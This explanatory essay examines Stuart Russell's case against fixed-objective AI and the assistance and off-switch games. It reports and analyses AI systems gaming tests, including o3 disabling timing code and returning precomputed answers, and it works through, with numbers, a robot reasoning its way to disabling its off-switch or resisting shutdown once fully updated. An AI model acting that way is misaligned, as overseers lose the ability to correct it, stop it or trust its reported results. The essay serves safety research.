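# Stuart Russell's "Artificial Intelligence: A Binary Approach" and the flaws of the standard model of AI

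## The chapter, its setting and its central terms

*Artificial Intelligence: A Binary Approach* (2020) is a book chapter by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It addresses the control problem, which is how people can build machines more powerful than themselves and still be sure of benefiting from them. In the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell thinks this model breaks down as machines become more capable. He wants designers to build machines that serve human preferences but are unsure what those preferences are.

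In the chapter's abstract, Russell sees "very little chance" that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly enough to guarantee good results when a more capable machine pursues them. An objective can omit something people care about or misdescribe something it includes. Russell therefore defends "provably beneficial AI", which he describes as the idea that machines should be able to learn people's underlying preferences by observing what people do, "to the extent that human values are revealed in our behavior". Even a very clever machine will learn little about those preferences where behaviour reveals little. The chapter then discusses the technical challenges of building such machines and replies to some possible concerns.

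The opening claim only denies a guarantee, so someone could accept it and still think that most machines with badly written objectives would do little harm. In *If We Succeed*, an essay in *Daedalus*, Russell (2022) goes much further and calls a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable" under current methods.

### From a conference talk to a book

The chapter very probably grew out of "Provably Beneficial AI", a talk Russell gave on 15 October 2016 at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI. In the conference programme, Russell said he would discuss the need for "a fundamental reorientation of the field", the arguments of those who dispute that need, the technical challenges, and some early results. The chapter's 2020 abstract follows nearly the same outline.

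*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Liao, 2020) contains seventeen essays and came partly from this conference. In *Resenha do livro Ethics of artificial intelligence, de Matthew Liao*, a review in Portuguese, Kaufman (2021) counts twelve of the conference's speakers among the book's thirty contributors. Russell's chapter is on pages 327 to 341, in the part on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wendell Wallach and Steve Petersen, who spoke in the same session as Russell, wrote or co-wrote other chapters in that part.

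Reviewers were unenthusiastic about these long-term chapters. Kaufman thought machine learning was then too limited for scientific evidence to settle their predictions either way, and advised leaving the long term to science fiction. Symons, writing in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* after large language models had arrived, found that many of the later chapters depended on unrealistic forecasts of an imminent "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours. Neither criticism weakens Russell's argument much. He had already answered a version of it in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an essay with almost the same title as the talk. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take, and that concern about superintelligence does not depend on its being near.

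That essay is one of several texts in which Russell makes the same case to different readers. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) makes it at book length for a general audience. *If We Succeed* came two years after the chapter, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* covers much of the same ground in a few pages. Russell presented the case again at Oxford in February 2025, in a talk that Cheng summarised in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. The main sentence of the chapter's abstract appears almost word for word in the 2022 essay.

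The abstract gives the chapter's thesis. Massaguer Gómez, in *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Russell wants machines to be uncertain about human objectives and to learn from observing people, so that they don't take undesirable routes to a goal or look for ways to avoid being switched off. Kaufman adds that Russell distinguishes systems that are better at making decisions from systems that make better decisions. The fuller reasoning comes from Russell's other writings. The 2017 essay defines utility and reward and gives an early wording of his three principles. *Human Compatible* has the name "standard model" and the later wording of the principles, and *If We Succeed* explains "unary" and "binary".

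Russell's use of "provably beneficial" has changed over these years. In his January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) used it for a theorem he hoped to prove, that the human is better off with the robot. His essay of that year reports such a result for some simple cases, under assumptions he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)". By 2024, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he was asking for "formal mathematical guarantees and a lot of apparatus around that", and Cheng describes the Oxford version as AI whose actions such guarantees can bound and control. A theorem about someone's expected benefit inside a model is much more limited than a bound on what a working system will do. Russell used the more limited sense in 2017 and again in 2022, so the natural reading of the phrase in the chapter is AI that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to leave people no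 worse off in expectation.

### Agents, utility and reward

Russell takes the vocabulary of his argument from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, including people, robots, companies and even thermostats. In AI, the word does not imply acting on somebody else's behalf.

Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to someone. Since people seldom know exactly what an action will lead to, the theory compares actions by their expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by probability:

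EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

Here *a* is an action, and the sum runs over every outcome *s* that might follow from it.

Russell's 2017 essay gives the example of a person enjoying a garden, for whom smelling a rose is good and pricking a finger on a thorn is bad. We can assign invented values of +2 to the scent and −5 to the prick, and assume that leaning in always brings the scent and brings a prick with probability *p*. Leaning in then has an expected utility of 2 − 5*p* and walking past has 0, so leaning in is better whenever *p* is below 0.4.

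A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour. Russell writes it R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward for getting from situation *s* to situation *s′* by action *a*. The utility of a situation is the expected sum of all future rewards (often with later ones discounted), assuming that the agent acts as well as it can from then on. Reward and utility can therefore differ greatly. The scent of a rose in a garden brings a person the same small reward whether they are about to get married or begin a long prison sentence, but the utility of being in the garden at that moment depends on which of these lies ahead. In backgammon, the reward function can be written in one line, as zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, but the utility of a position halfway through is a very complicated average over all the remaining dice rolls.

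Adding up rewards like this assumes that the desirability of a whole stretch of life is a sum over its steps. Economists derive this from an assumption they call stationary preferences. Russell remarks in passing that nobody wants to smell a rose a hundred times in a row. A reward function can reflect this only if the description of the situation includes how many times the person has already smelled the rose.

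### How AI came to define intelligence

In several of these texts Russell traces the field's idea of intelligence back to Aristotle, who wrote that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should choose the action with the best average outcome. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced the external quantities being averaged, typically money, with utility, which is internal to the person, so the same sum can matter more to one person than to another.

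John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned these ideas into a set of axioms in 1944. One axiom, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. The axioms require preferences to be consistent but don't restrict what the agent prefers.

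When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a working notion of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thinking and others pursued logical reasoning, but the field adopted rationality in the sense just described. By this definition, the better a machine is at choosing actions that are likely to fulfil its objectives, the more intelligent it is. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them.

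In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this scheme the standard model. A route-planner gets a goal and a cost function, and finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from the rewards that follow its actions, gets a reward function and looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. Neighbouring fields work in the same way. Control engineers minimise a cost function when they design the systems that run jumbo jets and insulin pumps, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the standard model a pillar of twentieth-century technology.

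Everyone in this history takes the objective as given. That does no harm in the case of Aristotle's doctor, because the objective is the doctor's own. Russell traces the mistake to "transferring a perfectly reasonable definition of intelligence from humans to machines". Unlike people, machines are not entitled to pursue their own objectives, and a machine that achieves the objective someone gave it may or may not make anyone better off.

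### Their objectives and ours

Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* is to replace intelligent machines, defined as those whose actions are likely to achieve *their* objectives, with beneficial machines, whose actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives. His lecture slides of 8 September 2020, nine days before the chapter's publication date, contain the same contrast.

"Unary" and "binary" are terms from logic, where a unary property belongs to one thing and a binary relation holds between two. Intelligence in the standard model is unary because, given the objective, an observer can judge a chess program by its moves alone. Benefit is binary because judging whether a household robot is beneficial requires asking for whom. A robot that brews excellent coffee every morning may be a nuisance to a tea drinker. In *If We Succeed*, Russell contrasts a unary model of "decoupled machines pursuing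 fixed objectives" with a "binary coupling between machines and humans".

Russell seems to have adopted the terms "unary" and "binary" after 2017. He ended his essay of that year by calling for AI to move from studying "pure intelligence, independent of the objective" to studying provably beneficial systems. The 2022 essay ends with nearly the same sentence, but describes the move as one from a "unary notion" to a "binary notion". The chapter came out between the two essays, and the "binary" in its title presumably has the sense that Russell spelled out two years later.

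Russell has in mind a continuing relation between the machine and people. The standard machine also has a relation to people, since a person wrote its objective, but it receives information about what they want only once, when they specify that objective. In Russell's proposal, this information keeps flowing while the machine runs, and he names this flow as the primary difference between the two approaches.

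Russell still gives the robot a fixed objective. In the 2017 essay he says explicitly that the robot's objective is always to optimise reward for the human, though it does not know what that reward is. If people could state the reward completely and correctly, this uncertainty would disappear and Russell's approach would reduce to the standard model, which is why the standard model works perfectly well for a game on a simulated board.

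### The three principles

In *Human Compatible* Russell condenses the proposal into three principles. He means them as a guide for researchers, and does not expect AI systems to follow them as explicit laws. In substance they are:

1. The machine has one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

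Under the principle about serving preferences, the machine has no self-interest. It places no intrinsic value on its own survival, though it might still protect itself to stay useful, or because its owner would resent paying for repairs.

Russell calls the principle of uncertainty the key to beneficial machines. A machine that is uncertain about its objective can gain from asking permission and accepting correction, which a machine that knows its objective perfectly has no reason to do. He and his colleagues develop this idea mathematically in what they call assistance games.

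Russell counts many things as behaviour, including choices, commands, requests, inaction, artifacts and social structures. The principle gives the machine something to learn from and ties "preference" to something observable. Russell thinks it would probably be meaningless to say that a supposed preference existed if it made no difference to any choice a person made, or would make in any circumstances.

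Russell changed "human values" in the 2017 version of the principles to "human preferences" in the 2019 version because the older word kept misleading people. In economics and AI, "value" is roughly a synonym for utility and applies to anything "from pizza to paradise". In ordinary speech, values are what people consult in a moral dilemma, so audiences kept asking Russell whose values he was planning to install. He wants machines to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer, and was not planning to install anyone's values.

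Russell uses "preference" in a very broad sense. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience, and then saying which is better or that they are equally good. In *If We Succeed* he gives the technical version, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery assigns a probability to each future.

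A single sentence of the chapter's abstract uses "human values" for what behaviour reveals and "human preferences" for what machines should learn from it. "Preferences", the newer term, avoids suggesting that researchers at Berkeley are choosing a morality for everyone else. It also leaves open whether a preference is a good one to have, an omission that Wallach and Shannon Vallor criticise in their chapter of the same volume.

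## Why Russell thinks fixed objectives fail

The abstract of Russell's chapter rests its case on how hard it is to specify objectives. His essays of 2017 and 2022 add the claim that a capable machine with a flawed objective would also resist correction. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. People give a machine a fixed objective.
2. The objective leaves out or misdescribes something they care about.
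3. A more capable machine achieves the stated objective more fully, including at the expense of whatever the objective leaves out.
4. Such a machine also gathers resources and stops people from interfering, because both help with almost any objective.
5. So the more capable the machine, the worse the outcome for people.

An objective that leaves out something people care about leads to harm only if the machine can gain on that objective by giving up what was left out. "Win at chess" omits nearly everything people care about, but a stronger chess program harms nobody because it can't trade their health or money for a better position. In *If We Succeed*, Russell skips this condition when he writes that a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are enough to assure catastrophe.

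### What an objective leaves out

In the Greek story, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, and he starved. An exception for food would have saved him from hunger, but he would also have needed exceptions for water and his family, and listing exceptions only helps someone who can think of all of them.

Contracts between people have the same gaps, since nobody can write down what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses this parallel to argue that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem and not just poor engineering. Human workers can fill the gaps because they want to avoid doing what their community regards as wrong, but a robot with only a reward function has no such norms to draw on.

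Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when leaving something out of an objective does harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise every attribute at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until it reaches the highest attainable score on the stated objective.

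If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on something the objective mentions, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose a person has 10 units of effort to divide between x and y, and their true utility is √x + √y. An even split is best and gives a utility of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. A robot with the stated objective √x puts all 10 units into x, which gives the person a utility of √10 ≈ 3.16. The table shows how the robot changes the division, starting with only one unit in x.

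| x | y | Stated objective, √x | True utility, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The robot helps until it reaches the even split and does harm after that. The last unit does the most harm, because it adds only 0.16 to √x and takes 1 away from √y. A weaker robot that could get no further than x = 5 would have served the person better.

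The loss in this example is limited because y cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited, meaning the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact for every *u*.) An omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough for its loss to outweigh all the gains. The compactness condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met. Under these conditions, the loss is unlimited whichever attributes the designer mentions and whichever algorithm the robot uses.

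These are strong assumptions. Few real systems can reach the best attainable score, and the theorem doesn't show how soon the harm begins. More hopefully, the paper also shows that people can guarantee steady improvement by revising the objective at regular intervals, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, must let people step in, and must change the world slowly compared with how often they do.

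### Why a machine would resist correction

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made this point in a warning that Russell quotes in his 2017 essay. Wiener wrote in 1960 that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". People who can still interfere have a chance to correct a mistake in the purpose they gave the machine. In *If We Succeed*, Russell remarks that the third wish anyone makes to a genie is always to undo the first two.

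Russell bases his claim that people would lose this chance on Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent machines will tend to preserve their own existence, even without a survival instinct. A coffee-fetching robot would have a reason to avoid death even though death is not bad in itself for the robot, because, as Russell writes, "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off-switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If the time spent disabling the switch lowers its score by 0.01, disabling it gives 0.99, so the robot disables it. It would do the same for any chance of shutdown above 1%. The same reasoning applies to other goals, and to acquiring money or computing power, which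 raise the chance of success at almost anything.

But the calculation applies only if the robot knows it has an off-switch, foresees that someone may press it and can prevent that. A route-planner has a fixed objective but none of these abilities. Omohundro's argument therefore gives little reason to worry about most software, and much more reason to worry about systems that take themselves into account when making long-range plans.

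When people say that we can just switch a dangerous machine off, Russell replies, "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that." The reply is fair if the machine is superintelligent, but it leaves open how capable a machine must be before the off-switch stops working. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about why.

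### Seizing the reward signal

In his 2017 essay, Russell gives two reasons why it would not work to have a person reward a reinforcement learning system as it acts, instead of writing down the whole objective in advance. People often cannot accurately score what has just happened, and a robot that maximises the reward signal can do best by seizing control of it, for instance by altering the person so that they always give the highest reward. Researchers call this wireheading. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning excludes it through the assumption that rewards come from outside the environment, but a real robot and the person rewarding it are in the same environment.

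Russell proposes that the robot treat a person's rating, such as a 7, as possibly unreliable evidence about what they prefer, with no value in itself. A robot whose goal is to satisfy the person's preferences can then only lose by tampering with the evidence, just as a driver who wants petrol in the tank gains nothing by gluing the fuel gauge to "full", and loses useful information. Russell adds that a robot that has to maximise the person's *original* reward function gains nothing by changing the person into someone easier to please.

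The remedy depends on how well the robot understands what ratings mean. A robot that took every high rating as proof of satisfaction would still expect to do well by flattering whoever gives the ratings.

### The social-media example

Russell thinks something like this is already happening on social media. In *Human Compatible* he argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, rather than simply show them what they like. Since people with extreme political views are more predictable, he argues, it will push users towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He has since written more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

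An algorithm is rewarded for changing people only if it optimises over a long period. One that picks the post most likely to get a click right now isn't rewarded for changing users, though it may still change them as a side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds on simulated users. The long-term system got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 on the paper's scale. But when the researchers judged the same content by users' initial preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. The long-term system had shifted users towards preferences that made them easier to engage. A version with a penalty for such shifts got less engagement (5.28) but scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences.

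The researchers built this incentive into the simulation. They made users' choices less random when their preferences fell in certain ranges, so that steering people toward those preferences increased the algorithm's reward, and they warn that not all real settings will have this property. The simulation therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but it isn't evidence that such a strategy exists on any real platform.

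Most field studies have examined whether feeds that maximise engagement give people what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm chose for each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18).

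This is good evidence for the second and third steps of Russell's argument. The algorithm optimised for replies, retweets and similar behaviour, and did worse at showing people the political tweets they said they wanted. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, the obvious fix, also had a drawback. When the researchers tried it, hostility fell, but mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side.

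In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The accounts people followed tended to express values they shared (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). Replies may be part of the reason, because people often reply to posts they object to, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

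None of this shows that feeds change people, but an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, comes closer. They randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. People who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who already used it, and part of the reason seems to be that they kept following accounts they had found through it. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

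So an engagement-maximising feed can change political attitudes, and the change may last. But the experiment found no effect on polarisation, and it gives no sign that the algorithm had learned to change people because this made them more predictable. Better evidence will be hard to get, partly because platforms keep their systems secret, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes another difficulty: when a system's predictions improve, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed on their own, or the system has changed them. Russell's example works well as a case of omission, but his stronger claim about predictability remains a hypothesis.

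### Language models that game their tests

Language models offer a cleaner test, because researchers can read exactly what the models did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model o3 on programming and AI research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the code that measured the program's running time. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks where o3 could read the whole scoring function, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run.

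Unlike Midas, who did not foresee what his wish would do, o3 could recognise that it was cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether the plan just described followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. A machine can evidently have the knowledge that human workers use to fill gaps in a contract and still exploit gaps in its objective.

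Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, investigated what causes models to game their objectives. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty and the scoring program checks only that each answer has the right format. Some models invented a summary for the empty file. Every leading model tested gamed the objective at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers then compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since some of the models struggled before that training to get far enough in a task to cheat. That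 would still fit Russell's argument that greater capability is what makes a flawed objective dangerous.

Developers have made progress since. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), reward hacking rates ranged from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero down to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a November study of eight coding models, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. A low rate on one test is limited reassurance, though, because *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting does not predict what it will do in another. METR also warns that if developers punish the cheating they can detect, models may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Still, METR described the cheating it saw as relatively benign, and such cheating is far less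 serious than the loss of control that Russell predicts.

### Goals that nobody specified

METR adds in a footnote that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It takes the cheating as evidence of something o3 learned in training and carried over to the tests. This doesn't fit well with Russell's account of the standard model.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. It does not install the reward function in the network as a goal, and the network may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied reward during training. Researchers call one form of this "goal misgeneralisation". In a standard example, the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program rewarded for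 reaching the coin may learn to run to the right, and if someone moves the coin, the program runs past it.

This objection weakens Russell's diagnosis as an account of neural networks. In *If We Succeed*, Russell says that the dangerous objectives will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", but nobody can be sure that a trained network's objectives are ones we inserted. A network trained on a bad objective might never pursue it to the extreme that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes. Designers also face a second problem besides the one Russell describes, because even a perfect training objective might produce a network that pursues the wrong thing. Omohundro's argument still applies, because a machine that plans towards a goal has the same reason to avoid being switched off wherever the goal came from. The objection also affects Russell's proposal, since a designer who wants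 a machine to serve uncertain human preferences still has to get that aim into the machine.

In his 2017 essay, Russell argues that letting a machine choose its own objective would not avoid the difficulty of specifying one. The machine would need criteria for choosing, and those criteria would themselves be an objective that somebody had to get right. "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel", he writes. He also does not accept that a more intelligent machine would choose better goals, as some people expect from the idea that cleverer humans are more altruistic. He sees very little evidence that they are, and thinks that even if they were, we could infer nothing about machines from it.

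## How uncertainty about preferences leads a machine to defer

Russell and his colleagues use the assistance game to argue that a machine unsure of people's preferences will let people switch it off. The argument works only while the machine still has something to learn from the person's decision, and much of the criticism concerns what happens when the machine has nothing left to learn from it.

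### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for two players, a human and a robot. It goes like this:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value of θ, which stands for what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value was, and these probabilities are the robot's prior belief.
2. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
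3. Both players see the current situation *s* and choose their actions, *h* for the human and *r* for the robot.
4. Both earn the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ), but the robot does not see how large it is.
5. Each player sees what the other did, the situation changes, and they choose again.

The robot learns from the human's actions by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | h) ∝ P(h | θ) · P(θ)

The machine's new belief in a value of θ is proportional to its old belief multiplied by the probability that a human who wanted θ would have acted as the human did. The human "knows" θ only in the sense of acting on it. Russell compares this to how people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" but could not write it down as an acoustic rule.

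Because the players share a reward, the human can gain by teaching the robot. In one example from the paper, the human makes two items of stationery, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects the human to choose this way will conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If both players treat one of each as a sign of a nearly even preference, the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, and the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

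Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, does not allow for such teaching because it assumes that people act as if no robot were there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot that learns this way cannot become certain of the true goal from seeing an action that is best under both that goal and another one.

### Why uncertainty about an objective usually makes no difference

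Suppose a robot has to make someone a drink. There is a 60% chance that the person values coffee at 10 and tea at 0, and a 40% chance of the reverse. The expected value is 6 for coffee and 4 for tea, so the robot makes coffee. A robot that was certain coffee was worth 6 and tea 4 would do the same. The designer could therefore replace the uncertain reward with its average without changing what the robot does. This also works for long sequences of actions, because the expected value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their expected values.

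It stops working if the robot can ask. A robot that expects a truthful answer will make the right drink either way, so asking first is worth 10. A robot with the averaged reward would see no point in asking, since it already "knows" that coffee is worth 6. In symbols:

max E[R(a)] ≤ E[max R(a)]

On the left, the robot picks one action for all cases, and on the right, it finds out which case it is in before it picks. Russell suggests that the averaging trick may be one reason AI researchers almost completely neglected uncertainty about rewards, although they had worked on uncertainty about facts for more than twenty years.

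### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off-switch.

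A rational person allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the robot compares:

- acting: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. So its average can't be lower than the value of either alternative, and it is higher than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

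*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the average value is then 30, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is better by 8 points, which is the average harm that Alice's refusals prevent.

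Alice's decision is useful to Rob because it depends on U. If lightning were just as likely to hit the switch whether the hotel was good or bad, waiting would amount to choosing at random between booking and switching off, so its expected value could never exceed that of the better option. A robot with a fixed objective likewise learns nothing about that objective when a person presses its switch.

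### When people make mistakes

People don't always choose what is best for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off-switch. In the hotel example, let Alice make the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good hotel is worth 30 on average and a bad one −20, so deferring is now worth:

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 18 − 26e

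Booking at once is still worth 10, so Rob should ask only if Alice errs less than about 31% of the time.

For people who make mistakes, the original paper assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve and that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They found that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, U's average when positive and when negative, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case.

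Their formula can separate the two kinds of mistake. If Alice approves a fraction e of bad hotels but never refuses good ones, deferring is worth 18 − 8e. That never falls below 10, because Rob would have booked those bad hotels anyway. If she refuses a fraction e of good hotels but never approves bad ones, deferring is worth 18 − 18e, which falls below 10 once she refuses more than 44% of them. So mistaken refusals, rather than mistaken approvals, give a robot a reason to bypass someone. This is awkward because a cautious supervisor will make more of them.

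### Fully updated deference

Now suppose Rob learns more about Alice's tastes and concludes that U lies between 10 and 60. Booking is then worth 35, and deferring is worth 35(1 − e). If Alice never errs, the two choices are equally good, but if she errs at all, Rob should book without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model, where deferring to an imperfect person is never the best choice for a machine with no uncertainty.

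The table applies the same calculation to other beliefs. Except in the last row, Rob thinks every value in the range equally likely.

| Rob's belief about U | Acting | Deferring if Alice never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −5 to 60 | 27.5 | 27.7 | 0.7% |
| 10 to 60 | 35 | 35 | 0% |
| 99% chance of 60, 1% chance of −3,000 | 29.4 | 59.4 | 34% |

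Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this to raise an objection called the problem of "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, explains the objection. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has no reason to defer. A machine that foresees this also has a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

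The hotel example shows how this could happen. If Rob could disable the off-switch, find out by some perfectly reliable means whether Alice would like the hotel, and then decide, that would be worth 18, which is more than 18 − 26e if Alice ever errs. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective, but they acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and then choose.

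If Rob has learned Alice's preferences correctly, ignoring her mistakes does her no harm. Yudkowsky worries about a machine whose way of learning leads it to the wrong answer. The essay gives the example of a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, but once they have answered, it has no reason to let them stop it. People want an off-switch mainly for cases like this, where the designers got something wrong.

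Russell replied that the machine would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. It begins with a weak prior and converges gradually, and it could act on its current average only if it could learn nothing more. He had already written in 2017 that a machine "may never achieve complete certainty" about human values.

Some remaining uncertainty is not enough to make a machine defer, though. In the third row of the table, Rob thinks there is nearly an 8% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, yet he should ask only if she errs less than 0.7% of the time. The last row supports Russell better, because a 1% chance of a very large loss makes it worth deferring to someone who is wrong a third of the time. So a machine might stop asking about hotels and still ask before doing anything drastic, as long as it still takes the possibility of great harm seriously.

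Designers can't get a useful machine that defers just by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Wrong priors and wrong models of people

If a machine's prior gives zero probability to what a person actually wants, the machine cannot learn that preference by watching the person, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

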